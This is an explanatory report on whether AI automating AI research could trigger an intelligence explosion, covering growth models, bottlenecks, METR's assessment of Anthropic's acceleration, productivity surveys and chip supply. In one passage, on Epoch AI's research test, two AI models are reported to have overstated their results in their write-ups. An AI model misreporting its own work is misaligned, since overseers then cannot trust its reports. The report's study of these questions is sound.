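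AI research may have fewer weak links than the economy as a whole, because nearly all of it happens on computers. Companies can also work around tasks that AI does badly. Forethought imagines a lab with no human researchers that makes up for its AI's weaknesses with constant checking, testing and very long reasoning. This would seriously slow progress, but the lab could still do the tasks. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

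### Why a growth spurt can stall

The same arithmetic lies behind the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI improves only some parts of model training. If a developer needs two algorithms and their compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each:

**1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂**

Suppose AI improves only the second algorithm, which at first uses 90% of the compute. Suppose too that this algorithm improves as quickly as software does in the 17-month example, with each doubling taking 76% as long as the one before.

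| Doubling of A₂ | Time it takes | Total compute still needed | Monthly growth in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 55 | 14% |
| Second | 3.4 months | 33 | 17% |
| Third | 2.6 months | 21 | 18% |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 16 | 17% |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 13 | 14% |
| Sixth | 1.1 months | 11 | 11% |

Overall progress accelerates for the first three doublings, and an observer could easily take this for the start of an explosion. Progress then slows, even though the second algorithm is improving faster than ever. The first algorithm still uses 10 units, so the total gain can't exceed a factor of ten.

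The table overstates progress because it assumes that the second algorithm keeps accelerating on its own. In the full model, overall efficiency determines how capable the AI is, and a more capable AI improves the second algorithm faster. As overall efficiency levels off, the AI's contribution to improving the second algorithm levels off too. Progress picks up again only if AI starts to improve the first algorithm, and a series of such spurts could look like one long acceleration.

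### Using up the easy gains

AI may also run out of improvements it is able to find. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. AI agents pick cheaply and quickly but reach only the lower branches. People are slower and can reach the top. The share of apples still on the tree is:

**apples left = h × e^(−p−a) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)**

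Here h is the share within the agents' reach, and p and a measure how thoroughly people and agents have searched.

Suppose AI agents can find only 60% of the possible improvements, a million dollars of human research would find about 63%, and agents search at a tenth of the cost. It pays to use agents first and switch to people when an extra dollar buys the same progress from either. The switch comes after about $260,000, when agents have found 56% of all the improvements. People alone would have needed about $810,000 to get that far. Another $260,000 would then add 10 percentage points if spent on people, but only 4 if spent on agents.

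After the switch, people make progress at the same proportional rate as before, with a permanent head start worth about $550,000. In standard models, better AI makes research permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, each generation of agents produces a jump in progress, and then the old pace returns until a stronger generation arrives. Frequent releases could make the jumps look like a smooth trend.

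The early evidence fits this pattern. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training code of a small language model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but most were adjustments to settings. In a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible, people invented a new optimiser (the procedure that updates a model during training) that cut the time by 21%, while two of the AI contributions cut it by about 1% each.

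This makes it harder to express an agent's ability as an amount of human labour. Cunningham and Shetty equate the improvement agents could make to a well-studied algorithm in March 2026 with about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Either way, a second run doesn't add the same amount again, because the first has already found the easy improvements. Estimates of r come from human research, so they may be too optimistic about large numbers of agents that can all find only the same limited set of improvements.

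An explosion is still possible, because improvements to AI can help agents find further improvements that were previously out of reach. Whether one happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. If extending their reach by one point exposes enough new improvements to extend the next generation's by 1.2 points, the gains grow with every generation. If it exposes only enough for 0.8 points, the gains shrink and add up to five points. Cunningham and Shetty present this version as a proof of concept, and nobody knows how the improvements are distributed. Some parts of AI development probably have more improvements within easy reach than others. Agents can test new prompts and tools with little compute, but the value of a change to pretraining may become clear only in a large run.

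### An explosion in narrow skills

AI could overcome all these obstacles in algorithm design and still improve slowly at most other work, because the feedback loop needs only narrow skills. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, whether broader skills also accelerate depends on how much each improvement in algorithms raises them and whether that effect shrinks over time.

Algorithmic progress accelerates if making algorithms 1% more efficient speeds up their further improvement by more than 1%. If the speedup is 1.3%, for example, the growth rate of efficiency rises by 23% with every doubling of efficiency. But if each doubling also reduces the benefit to broader skills by 29%, because those skills depend increasingly on data that better algorithms can't supply, the growth rate of broader skills falls by about 13% per doubling. Medicine, management and construction could then change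 slowly even as algorithms improve ever faster. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

They also say it could spread if a system that was only trying to do better on benchmarks discovered a way to learn from very little data, which would be useful almost everywhere. Forethought relies on the same possibility. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning method behind AlphaZero worked for both games, and the transformer was designed for text but now also handles images and sound. With an efficient learning method, a thousand people could record their work for four months and give AI more than 300 years of experience of a job.

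Recordings would help with jobs that people already know how to do, but not much with discovering how an untested drug affects a cell. Companies might also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects most to share it eventually, perhaps only to train an AI system for their own use. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. That year begins only after automated researchers have found the efficient learning method, and Millidge's argument is some reason to doubt that they will.

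## How far has AI sped up AI research so far?

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it, but can't yet do all of it. METR's estimate, still the most thorough from outside, is that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI. On the available figures, the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Other estimates of AI's contribution range from a 19% slowdown to a 45-fold gain, largely because they measure different things, such as hours saved, lines of code or better models.

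### What the companies report

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Infobae (October 2026), citing the company's securities filing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September.

The amount of code has grown too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as earlier, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The securities filing reports more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. If lines of code measured productivity, Anthropic's engineers would have become over five times as productive in about three months, and no other evidence suggests a gain close to that size.

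Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to rate AI work. Even at face value, it implies a modest direct effect. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps people with much of the other 74%, which the estimate doesn't capture.

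OpenAI published a different kind of figure in July 2026, reporting that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but OpenAI gave only the ratio, so it could now be 5% or 50%. The figure measures how much compute OpenAI devotes to AI labour, which may differ from the benefit it gets in return. But research compute is scarce, so OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth more than the experiments those chips could otherwise have run.

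### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much better evidence, because METR could compare Anthropic's claims with the company's internal data. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

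The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Some of the evidence comes from unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training between July and October 2026. Before METR added the newest models, Anthropic's estimate was 1.7. The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

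METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but its overall uncertainty is wider than the statistical interval, and it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR includes models from other developers, the estimate falls to 1.4 times. METR suggests this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

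If the pace doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old level.

Software progress may have sped up by more than that. Growth in training compute also raises capability, and METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. If software and compute each used to contribute half of the progress, software's contribution would have to triple for the total to double while compute's contribution stayed the same.

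The acceleration is more certain than its cause. METR's statement about compute covers only training, so it doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

The arrival of reasoning models may be one cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four capability measures it examined, with no acceleration on the fourth. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, almost a year into the period METR uses as its baseline. A comparison with that period could therefore show some acceleration even if AI had done none of the research. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. It also says the estimate might be too low, partly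 because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

### What Anthropic kept private

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which relied on missing material. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

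The analysis of bottlenecks is the most important omission. METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. This finding bears directly on the main objections to an intelligence explosion, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it. METR is not confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

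Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions.

In August, Anthropic's public account of its progress was more modest than its private one, even though a company about to sell shares might have a reason to exaggerate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible.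 METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

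### Tasks that take people days

Tests on individual tasks show faster change than METR found for the company as a whole. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Models also match or beat the skilled people METR tested on most of its coding and optimisation tasks.

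The 27 hours are human working time, and a model usually finishes much sooner. Estimates for individual models are also imprecise. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

The usefulness of a model with a 27-hour horizon depends partly on how easily someone can recognise its failures. Suppose an agent attempts two 27-hour tasks and succeeds at one. If a person can check each attempt in an hour, two hours of checking yield 27 hours of work. If each check takes a day, the saving is much smaller. METR's tasks have clear answers, but new research ideas often don't, and an experiment can run without errors and still test the wrong thing.

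Automatic tests can miss a lot, even in ordinary software. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code that recent AI agents had written for a standard set of programming problems. All of the code passed the tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

Choosing what to do next is closer to research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude and human researchers on such decisions. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

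### When agents try to do research

Agents do worse when they have to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

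Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Their training data already described the human method, so their scores measure how well they could rebuild and apply an idea more than how well they could invent one. Such tests will become harder to repeat as published discoveries enter the training data of later models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and judges who have already answered a question may resist a different approach. Still, the agents failed outside engineering, in the part of research that benchmarks cover least.

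Chan and colleagues mention agents that found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did. An automated system also generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But the same researchers note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

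These results fit what Anthropic staff told METR. They said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though fully autonomous work may soon contribute more. A researcher with a good idea can benefit a great deal from an agent that builds and tests it overnight, even if the agent would never have thought of it.

### Twelve times as productive?

Developers have misjudged AI's effect on their own work before. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which of these tasks they could use AI for. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

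Those models are long out of date, so the trial is mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but it is still a good reason to doubt self-reports. In IBM's Japanese article about the trial, *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, co-author Nate Rush also points out that saving time is only one aspect of productivity.

Since then, most of the evidence on productivity has come from surveys. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI's effect around March 2026, asking separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the reported gains as 1.4 to 2 times. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

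The speedup on a task can differ from the value gained, because people change what they do when a task takes less time. A researcher who used to make two charts for each experiment might now use AI to make 20, each five times as fast as before. Without AI, she would not have made the extra 18, and they may add very little.

Estimates from the AI companies are higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. Anthropic staff then reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

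Few outsiders take these numbers literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic has not made clear what the fourfold figure means, how carefully it ran the survey, or how much it believes the result. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR calls the October polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

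Even if the polls were accurate, a twelvefold gain in staff productivity would be compatible with METR's estimate that progress has doubled. Labour accounted for only about a third of research spending in the OpenAI figures behind one estimate of r, and compute for the rest. If the two can partly replace each other and labour carries a weight of one-third, then:

**12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3**

Twelve times as much labour with the same chips would make research about 2.3 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if experiments are harder to replace with labour than this estimate assumes.

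Similar reasoning applies to the growth in code. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, contributing eight times as much code implies that individual Anthropic researchers are more than twice as productive. Less favourable assumptions give a lower figure. If writing code used to take a third of a researcher's time, and extra code can't substitute for the rest of the work, then writing code eight times as fast makes the researcher only 1.4 times as fast. The researcher still has to decide what to test, wait for the results and work out what they mean. Having to review eight times as much code could even slow some of that work.

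### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use these measurements to test whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. They estimate that a self-sustaining loop requires research productivity to rise by about 15% for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The calculation starts with the effect of better software on capability. Across many models, scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. If efficient software is as good as extra compute, doubling software efficiency adds:

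**6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points**

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, so each doubling of efficiency needs twice the research effort of the one before if it is to arrive as quickly. With no extra staff or chips, AI has to supply that effort. Progress accelerates only if 4.5 points of extra capability more than double research effort. Expressed per point, the condition is:

**gain in research effort per point > 1 ÷ (r × 6.5) = 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15**

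Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. By this test, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

For an estimate of the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and that the fourfold gain staff reported for Mythos Preview is correct. The average gain per point is then:

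**ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%**

To reach the threshold over those 16 points, research productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

The weakest assumption is that a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is very likely too high and that labour is only one part of research. If labour's weight is one-third, quadrupling it multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, and the gain per point falls from 9% to about 3%.

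### Redoing the calculation

The October polls allow a rough update. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have gained about 23 points between February 2025 and October 2026. If its pace nearly doubled after October 2025, as METR found, it would have gained about 36. The table shows the test applied to several reported gains.

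| Reported gain in staff productivity | Points gained | Gain per point if research effort rises equally | Gain per point if labour has a weight of one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (top of METR's survey range) | 16 | 4% | 1% |
| 4 times (Mythos Preview) | 16 | 9% | 3% |
| 12 times (October polls) | 23 to 36 | 7% to 11% | 2% to 4% |

Every figure is below the 15% threshold, including those that take the polls at face value. But the threshold is uncertain too. If software improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, instead of threefold, and research effort grows no faster than assumed, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The original 9% would then exceed the threshold, but the estimates that give labour a weight of one-third would not. OpenAI's spending on coding agents suggests that effort is growing faster, which would raise the threshold again.

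Averages over many points can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, since early coding assistants helped little and recent ones can take over whole tasks. Anthropic staff's reported productivity doubled in the few months between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If that took three months, the models would have gained about 3.5 points at the old pace or about 7 at the doubled one. The latest gain would then be 20% or 10% per point, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. With labour weighted at one-third, the two figures drop to about 7% and 3%. These estimates come from comparing two sets of informal answers, so they are better evidence of how quickly the result could change than of where it now stands.

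Another method avoids self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues show that the gain per point should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage increase in AI labour that would help as much as one extra point. Older estimates suggest that this percentage is about 15% to 30%. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 15% no share would be large enough. These estimates combine two studies of different tasks and older models, so they may not describe today's agents. They still show why OpenAI's 100-fold increase matters and why the actual share, which no company publishes, would be more informative than the ratio.

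METR's finding that progress doubled doesn't contradict these results. Anthropic's progress accelerated while the company was still adding inputs from outside the loop, whereas the threshold concerns what would happen if those inputs stopped growing. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still amplify the effect of growing inputs. At 9% per point, an initial gain in software efficiency leads to a further gain about 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on. The total is:

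**1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3**

With steady growth in staff and chips, such a loop would eventually make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help. At 3% per point, the factor would be only about 1.2, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate unless other causes contributed more. The factor also grows steeply near the threshold at which the loop could continue without new staff or chips. At 14% per point, it would be about 11, so research could be moving extremely fast before the loop reached that threshold.

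## Could chips, factories and investment keep growth going?

A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still keep accelerating if its supply of chips grows fast enough. So far, people have provided that growth by designing better chips, building factories and investing money. If AI took over this work, it would create further feedback loops and make an explosion more likely. But these loops would be slow because a new chip factory takes years to build.

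### Software, chip technology and chip production

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, better AI does better research on AI. Each cycle takes about three months if developers train a new leading model, and much less if they only improve an existing one. The loop closes fully only when AI does the work of all the technical staff at an AI company.

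In the chip technology loop, AI invents a better chip or manufacturing process, existing factories adopt it and produce a stock of new chips, and those chips run more and better AI researchers. The loop runs through companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto them. Each turn takes many months. A factory can often start printing a new design straight away, but if the improvement is to ASML's machines, someone has to build and install the new machines first.

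Forethought expects AI to take over this research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside hardware companies, so AI developers can't easily train on it. The tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea often means making something physical.

In the chip production loop, robots mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run the factories. More factories make more chips, which run better AI, which designs better robots. Each cycle takes years, and AI has to automate physical work across the whole supply chain. Robotics has progressed slowly compared with other areas of AI, so this loop would probably be the last to be fully automated.

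| Loop | Work AI has to take over | Delay per turn | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months; less for post-training | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Many months | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years | 80% | 90% |

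These percentages are Forethought's rough judgements and don't account for regulation or conflict. For software, they rest on an estimate that each doubling of the intellectual work going into research doubles efficiency 1.2 times, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, the equivalent figure, r, has historically been about 5. AI would add intellectual work but not equipment, so the relevant figure is lower, though Forethought thinks it is probably still above one.

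The case for chip production relies more on simple reasoning than on data. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories need, twice as many robots can build twice as much. If they also improve robot technology at all, output more than doubles. The main objection is that scarce raw materials could take more and more work to extract. Forethought replies that innovation has more than compensated for this in the past. That seems right for most materials over the past century, but no economy has had to double its mining output every year or two.

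### How two weak loops can accelerate together

The combined chances are higher because the loops reinforce each other. Better software makes AI more useful for designing chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who can improve software.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

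Cunningham and colleagues set out the condition as a matrix, M. The entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which input i accumulates faster when the level of input j rises by 1%. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it scales a combination of inputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged. Growth accelerates without outside help if:

**largest eigenvalue of M > 1**

For example, take two sectors, software (A) and chip technology (H), and keep the number of chips fixed. Better software lets each chip run more AI researchers, and so does a better chip, so the size of the AI workforce is proportional to A × H. Suppose a constant share of this workforce works on each sector, with λ at 0.6 and β at 1 in both, so that r is 0.6. Jones's equation then gives:

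**dA/dt = c₁ × A^0.6 × H^0.6**

**dH/dt = c₂ × A^0.6 × H^0.6**

The exponents are the entries of M:

| | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the speed of software discovery | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Change in the speed of chip discovery | 0.6% | 0.6% |

If chips don't improve, only the top-left entry of the matrix matters. It is below 1, so software progress slows, with each doubling taking 32% longer than the last. Chip progress slows in the same way if software doesn't improve. If both improve, the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix matters, and it is 1.2. When software and chips both double, the workforce quadruples, and discoveries in each sector come 4^0.6, or about 2.3, times as fast. They would only need to come twice as fast to keep growth steady, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year in every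 case, the first five take 9.4 years when one sector improves alone and 3.9 years when both improve.

With this shared workforce, the condition reduces to a simple sum:

**r for software + r for chip technology > 1**

If r is 0.6 for software, the contribution from chips therefore has to be only a little over 0.4. The historical figure for chips is about 5, so the condition holds even if intellectual work accounts for only a tenth of that. This is the best reason to think that a weak software loop wouldn't rule out an explosion.

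But the calculation assumes that AI has taken over research in both sectors. If people still did all the chip research, the matrix's bottom row would be zeros, the largest eigenvalue would fall back to 0.6, and progress would fade unless human researchers kept improving chips faster. The equations also assume that every better chip is used immediately, ignoring the many months that manufacturing takes.

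According to Davidson and colleagues, quite weak links between sectors could be enough to keep growth going. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and only 5% of research elsewhere, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough, but economists who model bottlenecks dispute whether they will be. The six-year date also calls for caution, because Ord's analysis implies that a true singularity would require the time per turn of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, and chip factories are perhaps the part of the system where that is least likely.

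### A slower start, in more countries

All three loops together produce what Forethought calls a full-stack intelligence explosion. In its gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to make AI progress accelerate without the third. Growth begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because each turn of the loop has to wait for factories, and then speeds up until AI progress doubles every few months or faster. Total chip production could rise by several orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

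A software explosion could also improve efficiency about a thousandfold, stall, and resume years later once robots had built more chip factories. Or it could go much further and produce AI that could shorten the delays in the other two loops, so there would be no noticeable pause.

A software explosion needs only existing chips and good algorithms, so it could happen inside one company, most likely an American one. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

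Improving chip technology would also depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and any of them could slow progress. A full-stack explosion would extend to mining, construction and energy. Forethought thinks this would favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand industry quickly and have fewer regulatory obstacles. Power over AI would be more widely spread than in a software explosion, and governments would have years instead of months to react.

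### Revenue that buys more compute

An AI company can get more chips without automating chip research, by spending the revenue from better AI on compute. It can then use that compute to improve its AI and earn more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same loop to a whole economy, with GDP in place of revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop already operates within individual companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, but investors paid for much of that growth before the revenue arrived.

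Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the eigenvalue condition for this case as a sum of three strengths, which has to exceed 1:

- the core software loop, in which better algorithms produce better AI researchers
- the loop in which revenue buys training compute and data, which improve AI directly
- the loop in which revenue buys compute for running AI researchers and their experiments, which improves algorithms

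A recent measurement of the core loop's strength lets us calculate how much the two revenue loops must add. If each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has made research 9% more productive, the core loop's strength is about 0.56, so the revenue loops must supply the remaining 0.44 needed to reach 1. Leaving out the third loop, doubling a company's training compute and data would have to raise its revenue by at least 36% (2^0.44 is about 1.36). If the productivity gain is instead 3% per point, the core loop's strength is only 0.19, and revenue would have to rise by about 75%.

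Both figures sound possible for a company whose products are improving quickly, but nobody has published the data to check them. Cunningham and colleagues list five further elasticities that researchers would have to estimate, and they leave these loops out of their calculation partly because the larger loops are slower. The condition also assumes that investment rises in proportion to revenue. That is reasonable for one company, which can double its chip orders without much effect on prices, but if every AI company doubles its orders at once, some of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more chips.

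### How fast is the supply of chips growing?

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The amount added each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards it. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

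Growth in raw computing power may understate the growth that matters most for AI researchers. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Most of the increase in raw capacity comes from making and buying more chips, and the rest comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But it hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An AI that designed a much better chip would have to wait for a similar changeover before its research sped up.

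Capacity is scarcer for some steps in making AI chips than for others. An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data, and a manufacturer joins them in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. AI companies could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they had almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory.

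TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Memory production looks harder to expand. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers have already reserved more than half of its production for 2027 and 2028. The company plans to spend at least about $30 billion on new capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025, but AI computing capacity is growing far faster.

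More money would help only after a long delay. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* mentions a new SK Hynix factory that will cost $13 billion and won't start operating until 2030. Samsung also expects memory shortages to continue for years. In *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, Wang (2026) attributes the shortages partly to AI demand and increasingly complex manufacturing.

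Companies that sell memory on long contracts benefit when customers expect a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. Three months earlier, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' fear that record spending on data centres would end in oversupply. That fear may limit growth, because a company that commits billions to a factory has to guess what demand will be when the factory opens.

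These delays matter most for timing. If software progress accelerated as in the 17-month example, nearly all the chips available during those months would come from factories that already exist or are under construction. AI could get more out of those factories by improving designs and reducing waste, but it could add few, if any, new ones in time.

### Electricity, building sites and debt

Chips also need power. By January 2026, the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that they would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the power use of all AI chips grew as quickly, it would match the world's present average electricity generation,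 roughly 3,500 gigawatts, in about seven years. More efficient chips would delay that, but so far they haven't stopped power use from rising.

Over the next few years, construction is probably less of a limit than memory. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. But they also need a site, permits and a grid connection, and residents who object to a data centre's power and water use can delay or block it. Better AI could speed up design and paperwork, but it can't easily overcome local opposition. Such opposition is one reason a full-stack explosion might move to countries where the public has less say.

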